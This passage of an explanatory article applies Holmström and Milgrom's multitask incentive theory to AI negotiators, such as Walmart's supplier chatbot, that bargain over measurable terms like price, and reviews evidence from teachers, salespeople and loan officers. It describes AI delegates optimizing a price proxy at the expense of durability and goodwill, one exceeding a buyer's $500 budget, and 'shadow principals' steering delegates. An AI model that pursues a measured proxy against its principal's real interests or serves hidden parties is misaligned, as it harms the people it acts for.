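# Multitask incentive theory and AI negotiators that optimize measurable deal terms

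## What does an AI negotiator decide, and which parts of a deal can be measured?

An AI negotiator is software that bargains over the terms of a deal for a person or a firm. Some follow rules their makers set in advance. Newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and bargain in ordinary written language. A retailer might use one to ask a thousand small suppliers for a lower price or more time to pay. The system makes the offers, answers the replies and, within limits, decides when to accept or walk away.

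In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when one party acts for another, rewarding the measurable part of the job can draw effort away from the parts nobody can measure. A commercial deal has both kinds of parts. The contract states the price, but no figure in it shows how long the goods will last or whether the supplier will help in an emergency. If a firm pushes an AI negotiator hard to get a low price, the rest of the deal may get worse, possibly by more than the firm saves.

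The *principal* is the person or firm for whom someone negotiates a deal. The *AI delegate* is the AI system that negotiates or buys on the principal's behalf. The *counterparty* is the human or AI system on the other side. A *third party* is anyone else the deal affects, such as people living beside the supplier's plant. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, use "principal" for any consumer or company that deploys such a system. The principal's identity is not always obvious. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", such as model providers and advertisers, whose interests may shape a delegate's behavior without the user's knowledge.

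### How a delegate gets its objective

The most visible source is a written instruction, or prompt. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to write prompts for the same language model. The organisers added standard facts about each exercise, and the delegates bargained with one another about 120,000 times in the study's first version. A prompt can also contain arithmetic. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) gave nine models the formula for their profit and a number for how much each round of delay would cost. The delay numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's and seller's shares that the experiment's design produced. A principal setting up a delegate can choose any delay number, even one that doesn't match what delay costs the firm.

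No prompt covers everything the principal cares about. Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons: the principal may be unable to state all of his or her preferences, and the delegate may misread the ones it receives. They expect misreading to decline as models improve, but the principal's limits may persist. A misread instruction can also be easier to notice than an unstated preference. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a simulated purchase in which the buyer had $500 to spend on a phone and the delegate agreed to pay $900. The buyer would see that mistake on the bill, but a buyer who cared about battery life and never mentioned it would get no such signal. Shahidi and colleagues add that some jobs need far less explanation than others. Someone selling a house may care only about price and speed, whereas someone buying one has views on light, parks, bedrooms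 and much else.

An objective can also enter through the score people use to choose between systems. Contestants in the Vaccaro competition could test a prompt and revise it before submitting. A firm that tries two products and keeps the one with the larger savings is selecting in much the same way, whatever the prompts contain, so it matters what the scores measure. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the value each delegate claimed for itself, the total value the two sides created, the number of turns they took, and the impression the delegate left on its counterpart. The last measure is unusual because it quantifies something close to goodwill. Liang and Xu scored the gains from trade, their division, delay, and contracts that lost money for one side. Their deal consisted of a quantity and a payment, so quality could not vary. Stocker and Lehr, citing earlier work on automated negotiation,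 say that the field has concentrated on efficiency metrics and given too little attention to process, intent and social compatibility.

Training is the least visible source. A developer can run a model through thousands of practice negotiations, score each result with a number called the training reward, and adjust the model so that behavior that earned high rewards becomes more frequent. The resulting tendency can persist under later prompts that never mention the reward.

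A *measured term* is a part of the deal that enters the delegate's instruction, score or training reward. An *unmeasured term* is a part that the principal values but the delegate's objective leaves out. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the objective uses in place of what the principal wants. Price is an excellent proxy for the worth of a tonne of standard road salt, but a poor one for the worth of a maintenance contract, because the cheapest bidder may be planning fewer visits.

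### Sorting the terms of a deal

A contract for industrial goods has many terms. The table sorts the usual ones by when the buyer can measure them and by what an outsider could later verify about them.

| Term | Measurable at signing | Seen only later | What a court could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The agreed amount | Extra charges, later increases | The amount agreed and paid |
| Payment days | The agreed number of days | Whether the buyer pays on time | The due date and the date of payment |
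| Delivery | The promised date | Punctuality | The date of arrival |
| Warranty | Its length and wording | How readily the supplier honours a claim | Whether a claim fits the wording |
| Quality | Whatever a specification or sample test covers | Wear, failures, ease of repair | Breach of a stated specification |
| Flexibility | Notice periods, options on volume | Help with a rush order | Written options only |
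| Goodwill | Nothing | Conduct over months or years | Nothing |
| Effects on outsiders | Very little | Some harms, often to people the buyer never meets | Breach of a law or a reporting duty |

The last column depends on contract theory's distinction between *observable* facts, which the parties to a deal can see, and *verifiable* facts, which one of them can prove to a court or another outside enforcer. Suppose a supplier's technician used to come out on Sundays when a pump failed, but stopped after a harsh round of bargaining. Buyer and supplier both know what changed, but a judge could do nothing about it because the contract never mentioned Sundays, and its drafters would have struggled to define "helpful". Almost all goodwill is observable but not verifiable. Durability often is too. An engineer can see that a part wore out early, but the supplier will say the buyer ran the machine dry,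 and an outsider may be unable to tell who is right.

Whether a term is verifiable is separate from whether the delegate's objective counts it. A two-year warranty is enforceable, but a delegate told to minimise price has no measure of its value and may give it up for a small discount. The principal can easily fix this by adding the warranty to the objective. Conversely, a satisfaction rating from the counterparty can be part of a score even though no court would enforce it. The difficult terms are those that can't be measured reliably on the day of signing or proven afterwards.

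### Where AI delegates negotiate now

Walmart is the best-documented user of AI negotiators. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, which Walmart managers co-wrote, reports that around 20% of the company's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation, because hiring more buyers would have cost more than they brought in. Walmart gave this work to a chatbot from Pactum. Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech article based on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that Darren Carithers, a Walmart vice-president, said in 2023 that Walmart sets the requirements and the software reports the result at the end. The article lists discounts, payment terms and the prices of individual products among the things the software negotiates.

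MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, an academic account from 2023, explains how those requirements are set. Before the chatbot contacts anyone, buyers and the heads of the business units define which trade-offs are acceptable, such as paying sooner in return for a discount, offering 60 days' written notice in place of a right to end the contract at will, or holding out the prospect of larger orders. The buyer then leaves the negotiation to the chatbot. The article describes such tools as deterministic, meaning they cannot produce a surprise result. Liang and Xu, writing in 2026 and citing Pactum's own site, describe the delegates at Walmart as language-model agents, so the technology may have changed since. A fixed menu stops the software from inventing a concession, but a supplier can still agree to the discount and recover the money by shipping lower-quality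 goods.

Firms differ in how much they let the delegate settle alone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system closes replenishment deals for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, while at Maersk, the Danish shipping company, a human expert approves the final agreement. It also reports that Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom have used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts, and that most companies start with simple, repeatable purchases. When products hardly vary between suppliers, the measured terms cover most of what the buyer cares about, so a delegate that focuses on price can do little damage. It can do more damage in maintenance contracts, where the measured terms leave out more of what the buyer cares about.

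Sources from 2026 show a few large buyers using AI negotiators heavily and many others interested in them. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that already use them for supplier deals at scale. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) found other retailers only starting to explore them; Guitar Center, for example, still deals with its vendors through ordinary purchase orders and shipping notices. Jain's *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (2026) summarises a survey of 240 senior procurement leaders at large enterprises, paid for by Zycus, which sells procurement software. It found that 82% were open to AI agents negotiating purchases and 6% were already using them to do so. Pactum claims more than 50 large customers and $55 billion of spending under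 management, though that figure may differ from the value of the deals its software has negotiated. Consumer use is at an earlier stage. The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Walmart announced in October 2026 that shoppers would be able to authorise AI agents to buy from it, under a spending limit or with approval for each purchase.

Published figures for Walmart's savings range from 1.5% to 10%. The lowest comes from the pilot, which covered things like shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 suppliers Walmart invited, against a target of 20%, and saved 1.5% on the spending covered, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, which takes the numbers from the Harvard Business Review article. By 2023 Walmart was reporting agreement with about 68% of the suppliers it approached and savings of 3%.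 Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the same 3% to Pactum. MIT Sloan Management Review gives an average of 7% to 10%. Vendors' claims include a 2.8% to 6.8% gain in profitability per supplier deal, which a Pactum co-founder gave to Fortune (2021), and the 18% average saving on software purchases that Vertice (2026) advertises for its own AI negotiator. Averaging these figures would be misleading because they cover different goods and years.

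They all count money. Pactum similarly reports 2,500 negotiations and a 10% improvement in payment terms from its work for Honeywell. Vertice's customers can tell its delegate to prioritize price, payment terms or contract length. Vertice reports the results as savings and days, although in one of its examples the delegate enforces a customer's data-protection policy. Genuine Cable Group, an American firm, was preparing a chatbot in 2023. The software provider was to take its fee out of the savings, which gives the provider a direct stake in the measured term.

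Evidence on the other terms is thin. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that business heads fear shoddy quality, inferior service and broken supplier relationships, but not how often these occurred. It cites surveys in which 67% of suppliers found Walmart's system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer, but these opinions of the process are little evidence about the goods. A case study from the Thunderbird School of Global Management mentions difficulty in maintaining supplier relationships during the Walmart and Maersk pilots. Revilla and Saenz, however, say that Vodafone kept its service quality high while saving significantly, though they give no figures for either. Some buyers include more than price in the objective. Walmart's electronic auctions, which are separate from the chatbot, use a scorecard that weighs quality, service, security and sustainability along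 with cost, so a price cut raises a supplier's ranking only as far as the weight on cost allows.

### A worked example: pump seals

A hypothetical purchase shows how a large saving can leave a buyer worse off. A firm buys pump seals, which last longer the higher their durability grade, *q*. A seal of grade *q* is worth 20 + 8*q* to the buyer and costs the seller 10 + 2*q*² to make. Competition has already reduced the seller's margin to 1 on any grade. The price is therefore 11 + 2*q*², and the buyer's net gain is the seal's value minus the price, or 9 + 8*q* − 2*q*².

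| Grade | Worth to buyer | Seller's cost | Price | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 | 28 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| 3 | 44 | 28 | 29 | 15 |

The buyer does best at grade 2. Moving up to grade 3 adds 8 to the seal's value but 10 to its price. Moving down to grade 1 cuts the price by 6 but the value by 8.

Now the firm has an AI delegate buy the seals, with an objective that counts only the price. The seller's margin cannot fall any further, so the delegate can lower the price only by choosing a seal that costs less to make. It buys grade 0 at 11, the lowest price on offer, and saves 42% on the old price of 19. But the buyer's net gain falls from 17 to 9 per seal, because the seal is worth 16 less and the price is only 8 lower. The seller still earns 1 and has no reason to object.

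If the seller had started with a large margin, the same delegate might have lowered the price by cutting into that margin without changing the grade, and the whole price cut would have been a gain to the buyer. A report that lists only the price and the percentage saved looks the same in both cases on the day of signing, and the difference appears months later, when the lower-grade seals begin to leak.

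## What does the multitask model of Holmström and Milgrom prove?

The seal buyer ended up worse off because the delegate's objective included price but not durability. The same problem arises in people's jobs. In 1991, people were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would drill the basic skills that standardized tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression, which the tests miss. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) worked out conditions under which the opponents would be right. In its model, a fixed wage can beat every scheme that pays for results, even when the measure of results is accurate and people respond strongly to money.

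The model is a principal-agent model, in which an *agent* works for a principal. Here the agent is a person who earns a wage. In most earlier models of this kind, the agent has a single task and chooses how hard to work at it. In the *multitask model*, the agent has several tasks and also chooses how to divide effort among them.

### Effort, pay and risk

The agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, t₁, t₂ and so on, written together as t. These efforts bring the principal a benefit, B(t), and the agent a cost, C(t), both measured in money. The cost stands for tiredness, boredom and whatever else the agent could have done with the time. Each extra unit of effort adds less to the benefit and more to the cost than the one before. The cost depends on all the efforts together, so an hour spent on one task can make an hour on another more tiring, and most of the article's results come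 from this link.

The principal can't see effort and has to rely on signals. A signal is x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the average result that the efforts t produce and ε is normally distributed noise with mean zero. For a teacher, x could be the class's average test score and ε could be the luck of which questions came up. The larger the variance of the noise, σ², the less reliable the signal. A task that nobody can measure can be treated as having a signal with infinite variance. The signals need not include the benefit B. A school, for example, may never observe the full value of what a teacher did.

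The principal pays a wage that is linear in the signal x, w = αx + β, where β is a salary and α is the *incentive strength*, the extra pay for each extra unit of measured result. When α = 0, the agent earns the same regardless of the signal.

There is an argument for linear pay beyond its convenience. Holmström (2016), in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for passing a monthly target. Late in the month, a salesperson who has already passed the target, or has no hope of reaching it, gains by pushing sales into the next month. A plain commission removes that temptation because every sale pays the same whenever it happens. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, developed this argument formally. They proved that if the agent can watch results accumulate and adjust effort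 along the way, then under certain assumptions about risk and noise the best contract is exactly linear in the final total. The linear model fits best for commissions and piece rates over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper on that year's economics prize, notes that the model doesn't explain why many contracts include a pay floor.

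Pay that depends on a noisy signal is risky, and the agent dislikes risk. The *certainty equivalent* of an uncertain wage is the sure amount the agent would accept in its place. In the model, the agent's utility from a wage w is u(w) = −e^(−rw), where r measures the dislike of risk. If the wage is normally distributed with mean m and variance v, average utility is −e^(−r(m − ½rv)), so the certainty equivalent is m − ½rv. Suppose r is 0.01 and the wage averages 100 with a variance of 400, so it typically falls within about 20 of the average. The discount for risk is ½ × 0.01 × 400 = 2, so the agent would accept a sure wage of 98 instead.

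Under linear pay on one signal, the wage has a variance of α²σ². After subtracting the cost of effort, the agent's position is

agent's certainty equivalent = αμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

This is expected pay, minus the private cost of the work, minus a charge for bearing risk. With several signals the last term becomes ½rαᵀΣα, where Σ holds the variances of all the noise terms and the links between them. The principal is indifferent to risk and expects to keep B(t) − αμ(t) − β. When the two positions are added together, the wage cancels, because one side pays what the other receives:

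joint surplus = B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

The best contract maximizes this joint surplus, because the two sides can divide it separately through the salary β. Changing β moves money between them one for one without affecting how the agent works. If they are considering a contract with a joint surplus of 10 and another would yield 12, they can switch to the second and adjust β so that each gains 1.

The remaining constraint is that the principal sets α but can't dictate effort, so the agent chooses t to maximize αμ(t) − C(t). For a single task whose effort is worth 1 per unit, Holmström gives the best α as 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. If rσ² and c″ both equal 1, α is 0.50. If there is no noise, or the agent doesn't mind risk, α is 1 and the agent receives the full value of each extra unit. Risk is the only reason for weak incentives in the one-task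 model. Holmström and Milgrom thought this left too much unexplained, since many firms pay fixed wages even where they have good, objective measures of output.

### Two tasks, one of them unmeasured

The article's first answer uses the example of a teacher. Let t₁ be the teacher's effort on basic skills, which a test measures, and t₂ the effort on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The only signal is x = t₁ + ε₁, so the school can tie pay only to t₁.

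The formula for the best α₁ needs some notation. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on each task, and C₁ and C₂ are the costs, called marginal costs. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each marginal cost rises as the teacher does more of the same task. C₁₂ is the amount by which an extra unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes* for the agent, as when a morning of drilling leaves the teacher with less energy for leading a discussion. If C₁₂ is negative, they are *complements*, and doing more of one makes the other easier.

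The teacher adds effort on basic skills until its marginal cost equals the reward, so C₁ = α₁. Teaching higher-order thinking earns no reward, so the teacher puts effort into it only until any more would become a burden, and C₂ = 0.

Now suppose the school raises α₁ a little. The teacher drills more. If the tasks are substitutes, the extra drilling pushes C₂ above zero, and the teacher cuts back on higher-order thinking until C₂ is zero again. Each unit gained on t₁ costs C₁₂/C₂₂ units of t₂. The school therefore gains B₁ and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, while the teacher bears an extra cost of α₁. Drawing out that unit also requires a larger α₁, which adds to the risk in the teacher's pay. At the best α₁, the net gain just equals the added risk charge:

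B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − α₁ = rσ₁²α₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for α₁ gives the formula in the article:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. The subtracted value is large when the unmeasured task is valuable (a high B₂) or when the tasks compete strongly (a high C₁₂/C₂₂). The denominator corrects for risk and weakens the incentive further when the agent dislikes risk, when the signal is noisy, or when effort responds little to pay. The formula holds as long as the agent puts some effort into both tasks.

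A numerical case shows how much the link between tasks matters. Let B₁ = B₂ = 1 and rσ₁² = 1, and let the cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + γt₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂)

The last term makes the first units of work pleasant, so the agent does some of each task even without a bonus. The parameter γ is C₁₂, which measures how strongly the tasks compete. The formula then simplifies to α₁ = (1 − γ)/(2 − γ²).

| γ | Best α₁ | Measured effort t₁ | Unmeasured effort t₂ | t₂ under a fixed wage |
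|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complements) | 0.86 | 3.14 | 2.57 | 2.00 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 (close substitutes) | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

When the tasks are independent, the best α₁ is 0.50, the same as in the one-task model. At γ = 0.5 it drops to 0.29, although the test is no noisier and the teacher no more risk-averse. Even a perfectly accurate test would not by itself justify rewarding the tested task at full strength. With σ₁² = 0, the formula gives α₁ = 1 − γ, which is 0.50 at γ = 0.5, whereas a one-task model would give 1.

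At γ = 0.5, a fixed wage produces 0.67 units of each kind of effort and a joint surplus of 2.00. The best incentive, 0.29, raises the surplus to 2.10. Full-strength pay, α₁ = 1, drives unmeasured effort to zero and cuts the surplus to 1.50, which leaves the two parties together worse off than under the fixed wage. But it also triples measured effort, from 0.67 to 2.00, so a principal who looked only at the test scores might well call the scheme a success.

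The best contract in this comparison still reduces unmeasured effort from 0.67 to 0.48, but the gain on the measured task outweighs that loss. Evidence that a reward has reduced unmeasured effort is therefore not enough to show that the reward was a mistake. One would also need to know what the lost effort was worth.

If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the formula can give a negative incentive. With B₂ = 3 and γ = 0.5, α₁ is −0.29, so the school would cut a teacher's pay for good test scores. That is hardly practical, because the teacher could let the scores drop without effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when an agent can lower the measured result without effort, the best incentive for a desirable and perfectly measured task may be exactly zero.

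When tasks are substitutes, a principal can encourage one of them by paying for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. The school has no measure of higher-order thinking, so it can encourage it only by paying less for test scores. Economists call a deliberately weakened incentive *muted*.

### The home contractor and the case for a fixed wage

The table suggests that the incentive should disappear as the tasks become perfect substitutes. Proposition 1 in the article proves a version of this, using the example of a contractor who remodels a home. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why such contracts so rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are frequent and can badly disrupt the owner's life. Commercial construction contracts often do reward it, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial work being more standardized, so the buyer can specify and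 monitor its quality. A homeowner finds it much harder to measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They concede that another plausible reason is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void a deadline clause anyway. They give no figures on how common either kind of contract is, so the example illustrates the theorem but does little to test it.

The article swaps the numbering of the tasks for this example. Keeping task 1 as the measured one, let t₁ be effort on finishing promptly and t₂ effort on care and courtesy. The proof uses four assumptions:

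- The contractor's cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. An hour is an hour, whichever task it goes to, so the tasks are perfect substitutes.
- Care is essential. If t₂ = 0, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however quickly the contractor finishes: B(t₁, 0) = 0.
- The contractor likes to do some work. The cost C is lowest at a positive total, t̄, and only effort beyond t̄ requires extra pay.
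- When two ways of dividing the effort are equally good for the contractor, the contractor follows the homeowner's wishes.

Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract is a fixed wage (α = 0). They compare the joint surplus under a fixed wage with the joint surplus under a bonus (α > 0) and under a penalty (α < 0).

Under a fixed wage, α = 0, pay doesn't depend on anything the contractor does. The contractor puts in total effort t̄, where the cost is lowest, and is indifferent about how to divide it. The homeowner asks for the division that produces the largest benefit, B*, which is positive because some of the effort goes to care. The wage carries no risk, so the joint surplus is B* − C(t̄).

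With a bonus for speed, α > 0, moving an hour from care to speed raises the contractor's pay and leaves the cost of effort unchanged, so the contractor moves every hour. Care falls to zero, and the job is worth nothing. The parties' joint surplus is then −C(t₁) − ½rα²σ², which can't exceed −C(t̄), because no amount of effort costs less than t̄. The bonus therefore leaves the parties worse off than a fixed wage by at least B*.

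With a penalty for speed, α < 0, the contractor avoids all effort on speed and spends t̄ on care. The homeowner could have asked for that division under a fixed wage and avoided the risk charge. A penalty can't do better. (The printed proof has the contractor working less than t̄ in this case; the contractor's own best choice is exactly t̄, and the conclusion holds either way.)

If the contractor is indifferent to risk (r = 0), the risk charges vanish, but the fixed wage is still better than any bonus. When the tasks are perfect substitutes, even a bonus of one cent an hour is enough to make the contractor shift all effort away from care. Real people rarely treat tasks as perfect substitutes, and the effect is more gradual in the two-task formula. At γ = 0.9, the best incentive is 0.08, which is small but still positive.

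### The unpaid work behind the proof

The case for the fixed wage depends mainly on the assumption that the contractor does some work without extra pay. If t̄ were zero, so that he did none, a fixed wage would produce no work and a bonus would produce speed without care, which is worthless, so the homeowner would do best not to hire anyone.

The same change alters the numerical case. With γ = 0.5 and the term −(t₁ + t₂) removed, no unit of work is pleasant, so the agent puts nothing into the unmeasured task under any positive or zero incentive. The best α₁ rises from 0.29 back to 0.50 because there is no unmeasured effort left to protect. Weakening an incentive helps when the agent has some other reason to do the unmeasured work. Unpaid effort can therefore determine the best contract in the multitask model. Holmström and Milgrom note that one-task models could ignore it because it made no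 difference to the best contract.

The contractor must also be willing to divide the unpaid effort as the homeowner wishes, which the article assumes rather than derives. With perfect substitutes and a fixed wage, the contractor has no reason to prefer one division over another, so a request is enough. But a slight preference for fast work, or the hope of starting the next job early, would be enough to change the division. The two-task formula is less sensitive to such preferences, because when the tasks are imperfect substitutes, the agent's own costs determine the division.

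The assumption that care is essential is stricter than necessary. A pump seal of grade 0 is still worth 20 to its buyer, so durability isn't essential in the sense of Proposition 1. Later in the article, in a model of who should own a firm's assets, Holmstrom and Milgrom replace it with a milder assumption. A fixed wage remains best for an employee as long as dividing the unpaid effort between both tasks creates more surplus than the measured task could create alone. If the measured task could create more alone, and the risk cost is small, the principal should pay for that task and accept that the other will be neglected.

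### Where the result stops or reverses

The argument against strong incentives depends on the tasks being substitutes in the agent's cost, and it reverses when they are complements. At γ = −0.5 the best α₁ is 0.86, compared with 0.50 for independent tasks, because rewarding the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one. For example, a teacher who learns each student's weak points while preparing them for a test may find it easier to lead a good discussion afterwards. The school should then pay more for test scores than it would if thinking skills didn't matter.

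In the general solution, only the links between tasks in the agent's cost enter the formula directly, while links in the benefit, B, matter only through the values of B₁ and B₂. For example, basic reading and critical thinking may be complements in students' learning, since a child who reads fluently can reason about harder texts. That link raises B, but the teacher doesn't receive B, so the link gives the teacher no reason to spend time on critical thinking when only reading scores earn money.

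A 1996 study by Slade, summarized by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, found that contracts between oil companies and petrol stations fit this pattern. Some stations also repair cars, which takes attention away from selling petrol. Others run a convenience store, which helps petrol sales because shoppers also fill up. Slade found that pay depended more strongly on petrol sales at stations with repair shops than at those with stores. Competition between tasks went with a stronger incentive here, the opposite of the teacher's case, because the station already had a strong reason to promote repairs and the oil company had to match it. The incentive for any one task therefore depends on what the agent gains from all the others. The study supports the model's account of substitutes and complements, but its evidence is about how firms write contracts, so it does not show how much petrol sales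 would have suffered under a different contract.

Incentives can also do harm when the measure is faulty. Holmström describes a variant in which the principal values only t₁ but the measure counts t₁ + t₂, where t₂ is effort spent on inflating the result. For example, in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Suppose the agent's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² and there is no noise. An agent paid α per unit of the measure then puts α into each activity, and the joint surplus is α − α². The surplus peaks at α = 0.50 and falls to zero at α = 1, where the total cost of effort equals the value of t₁. The two activities are independent in the agent's cost, so this harm doesn't require them to be substitutes, unlike the displacement of higher-order thinking.

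The multitask problem also requires the agent and the principal to want different things. Holmstrom and Milgrom remark that if B = −C, the two share the same objective, and α = 0 achieves the *first best*, the outcome the principal would choose if effort were fully visible and enforceable. Here −C is the agent's own payoff from the work, so an agent who maximizes it also maximizes B without any bonus. A reward for one measured task can then only pull the agent away from the best choice. If B and −C differ, there can be an incentive problem even when the agent is indifferent to risk. The standard remedy is to give such an agent the whole benefit in return for a fixed fee, as in a franchise, but that fails when nobody can observe B well enough to transfer it.

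## Does rewarding one measure damage the others when people do the work?

The multitask model is hard to test because the harm it predicts falls on work that the employer doesn't measure, so someone else has to measure it. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) hired inspectors in Chinese factories to check the quality of workers' output without the workers' knowledge. The managers saw only quantity, and the workers could earn a bonus for producing more. The study includes more than 2,200 observations on 126 workers.

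The result depended on how the workers' base pay was set. Hong and colleagues reported in a 2013 draft that workers on a flat wage produced far more under the bonus, but the quality of their work dropped sharply. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only a little more. In the draft, Hong and colleagues described the quality of these workers' output as unaffected, but in the 2018 article they said only that the trade-off was not statistically significant. The multitask model can explain the difference between the two groups if the piece rate had already led workers to cut their care to about the minimum they could get away with, so the bonus could not reduce it much further.

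A randomized trial in 100 rural Kenyan schools tested incentives for teachers, Holmström and Milgrom's main example. Half the schools, chosen at random, joined a program that rewarded teachers for their students' exam scores (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, 2008). According to *Teacher Incentives* (2010), the published article on the trial, scores rose on the exams that counted toward the reward but not on unrelated ones. Teachers did not come to work more often or assign more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, reports that the gains fell away once the program ended.

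The Kenyan teachers raised test scores mostly by improving pupils' exam technique rather than their learning, but there is little sign that they neglected anything else to do it. Attendance, homework and the dropout rate did not change. This is closer to Holmström's case of effort spent on inflating a measure than to the case in which test preparation displaces the teaching of higher-order thinking.

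By contrast, a randomized trial in India found gains in subjects that did not count toward teachers' bonuses. Students whose teachers earned individual bonuses scored 0.52 standard deviations higher in science and 0.30 higher in social studies than students in schools without bonuses. A gain of 0.52 would move an average student to about the 70th percentile. A likely reason is that the subjects are complements in learning. A child who reads and calculates better can also follow a science lesson better, even if the teacher spends no extra time on science.

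### Discounts that bought an earlier signature

Salespeople are a closer match for an AI delegate than teachers are, because they strike deals. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading vendor of enterprise software. Its commission rate rose with a salesperson's total sales, so the same deal could earn the salesperson far more in one quarter than in the next. The dataset covered close to 8,000 deals made by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average value of about $350,000 and an average discount of more than 30%, according to *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014), an article by a former employee of two enterprise software firms. About three quarters of the sales closed on the last day of a quarter.

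A salesperson can earn more by cutting the price if it gets a deal signed before her commission rate falls. Suppose, using invented rates, that after a good quarter she earns 20% on anything more she sells, but next quarter she will start again at 5%. A $350,000 deal would earn her $17,500 if it closed next quarter. If she offers the customer another 10% off to sign now, the price drops to $315,000 and she earns $63,000. The vendor loses $35,000 in revenue and pays $45,500 more in commission, for a sale it would have made a few weeks later anyway.

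For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if the deal had closed a quarter earlier or later, and compared this with the discount. Salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in the quarters when closing paid them more. Larkin estimated that the mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. He also ruled out that the vendor was just charging less to customers who would not have paid more.

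A reader of Kwak's article, who claimed 25 years in the industry, attributed the push at the end of a quarter to managers trying to meet their own sales targets. In his experience, a salesperson could rarely give a discount above 30% without approval. That may explain part of the rush, but it doesn't easily explain Larkin's finding that discounts followed the individual salesperson's gain from the timing. He added that software companies had taught their customers to wait for the end of the quarter. If so, the commission plan also weakened the vendor's position in later deals, because customers had learned what its salespeople were paid for.

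The vendor could measure the discount, since it appeared on every invoice. The salesperson's commission also depended on it, but at a rate of 20% she lost only 20 cents for every dollar she gave away. An agent can therefore trade away a term that is fully measurable and counts in its reward, because the term's weight is too small.

Larkin's 6% to 8% is the cost of the gaming alone and doesn't include any sales the plan added. Kwak points out that the plan may have made people work enough harder to cover the loss. Freeman, Huang and Li, in *Nonlinear Incentives, Worker Productivity, and Firm Profits*, found something similar at a large Chinese insurance company that raised its agents' sales targets and rewards. The agents bunched their sales and gamed the system in other ways, but the rise in productivity far exceeded those costs. In one anecdotal case, Thoughtworks, a software consultancy,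 abolished sales commissions in 2013 and restored them in 2018 because its sales work had become unacceptably less effective, according to a note on Fowler's *Eliminating Sales Commissions* (2013).

More recently, a car manufacturer considered paying dealers their sales bonuses in advance and taking them back from those who missed their targets, on the theory that people work harder to avoid a loss. Researchers persuaded it to run a randomized trial at 294 dealerships first. Pierce reports in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* that prepayment cut sales by an estimated 5% and cost $45 million in revenue over four months. The bonuses covered two groups of models, and the drop came from the group with the smaller bonus, according to Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024), as one would expect if dealers concentrated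 on keeping the larger bonus and neglected the smaller one. The amounts at stake were the same in both arms of the trial, so the way a firm presents a target can change what people neglect.

Interviews suggest that salespeople game incentives in many ways besides shifting the timing of sales. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) groups the practices described in interviews into eight categories, including sandbagging (holding sales back for a later period), falsified data and invented customers. Interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how much damage they do.

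### Loan officers paid by volume

The best evidence on deal terms comes from *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), which studied small-business lending at one of the largest commercial banks in the United States. The bank's loan officers had long earned a fixed salary for screening applications. In 2005 the bank wanted them to go out and find borrowers, so it switched about half of the officers in its New England division to 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollar amount lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on the speed of the decision.

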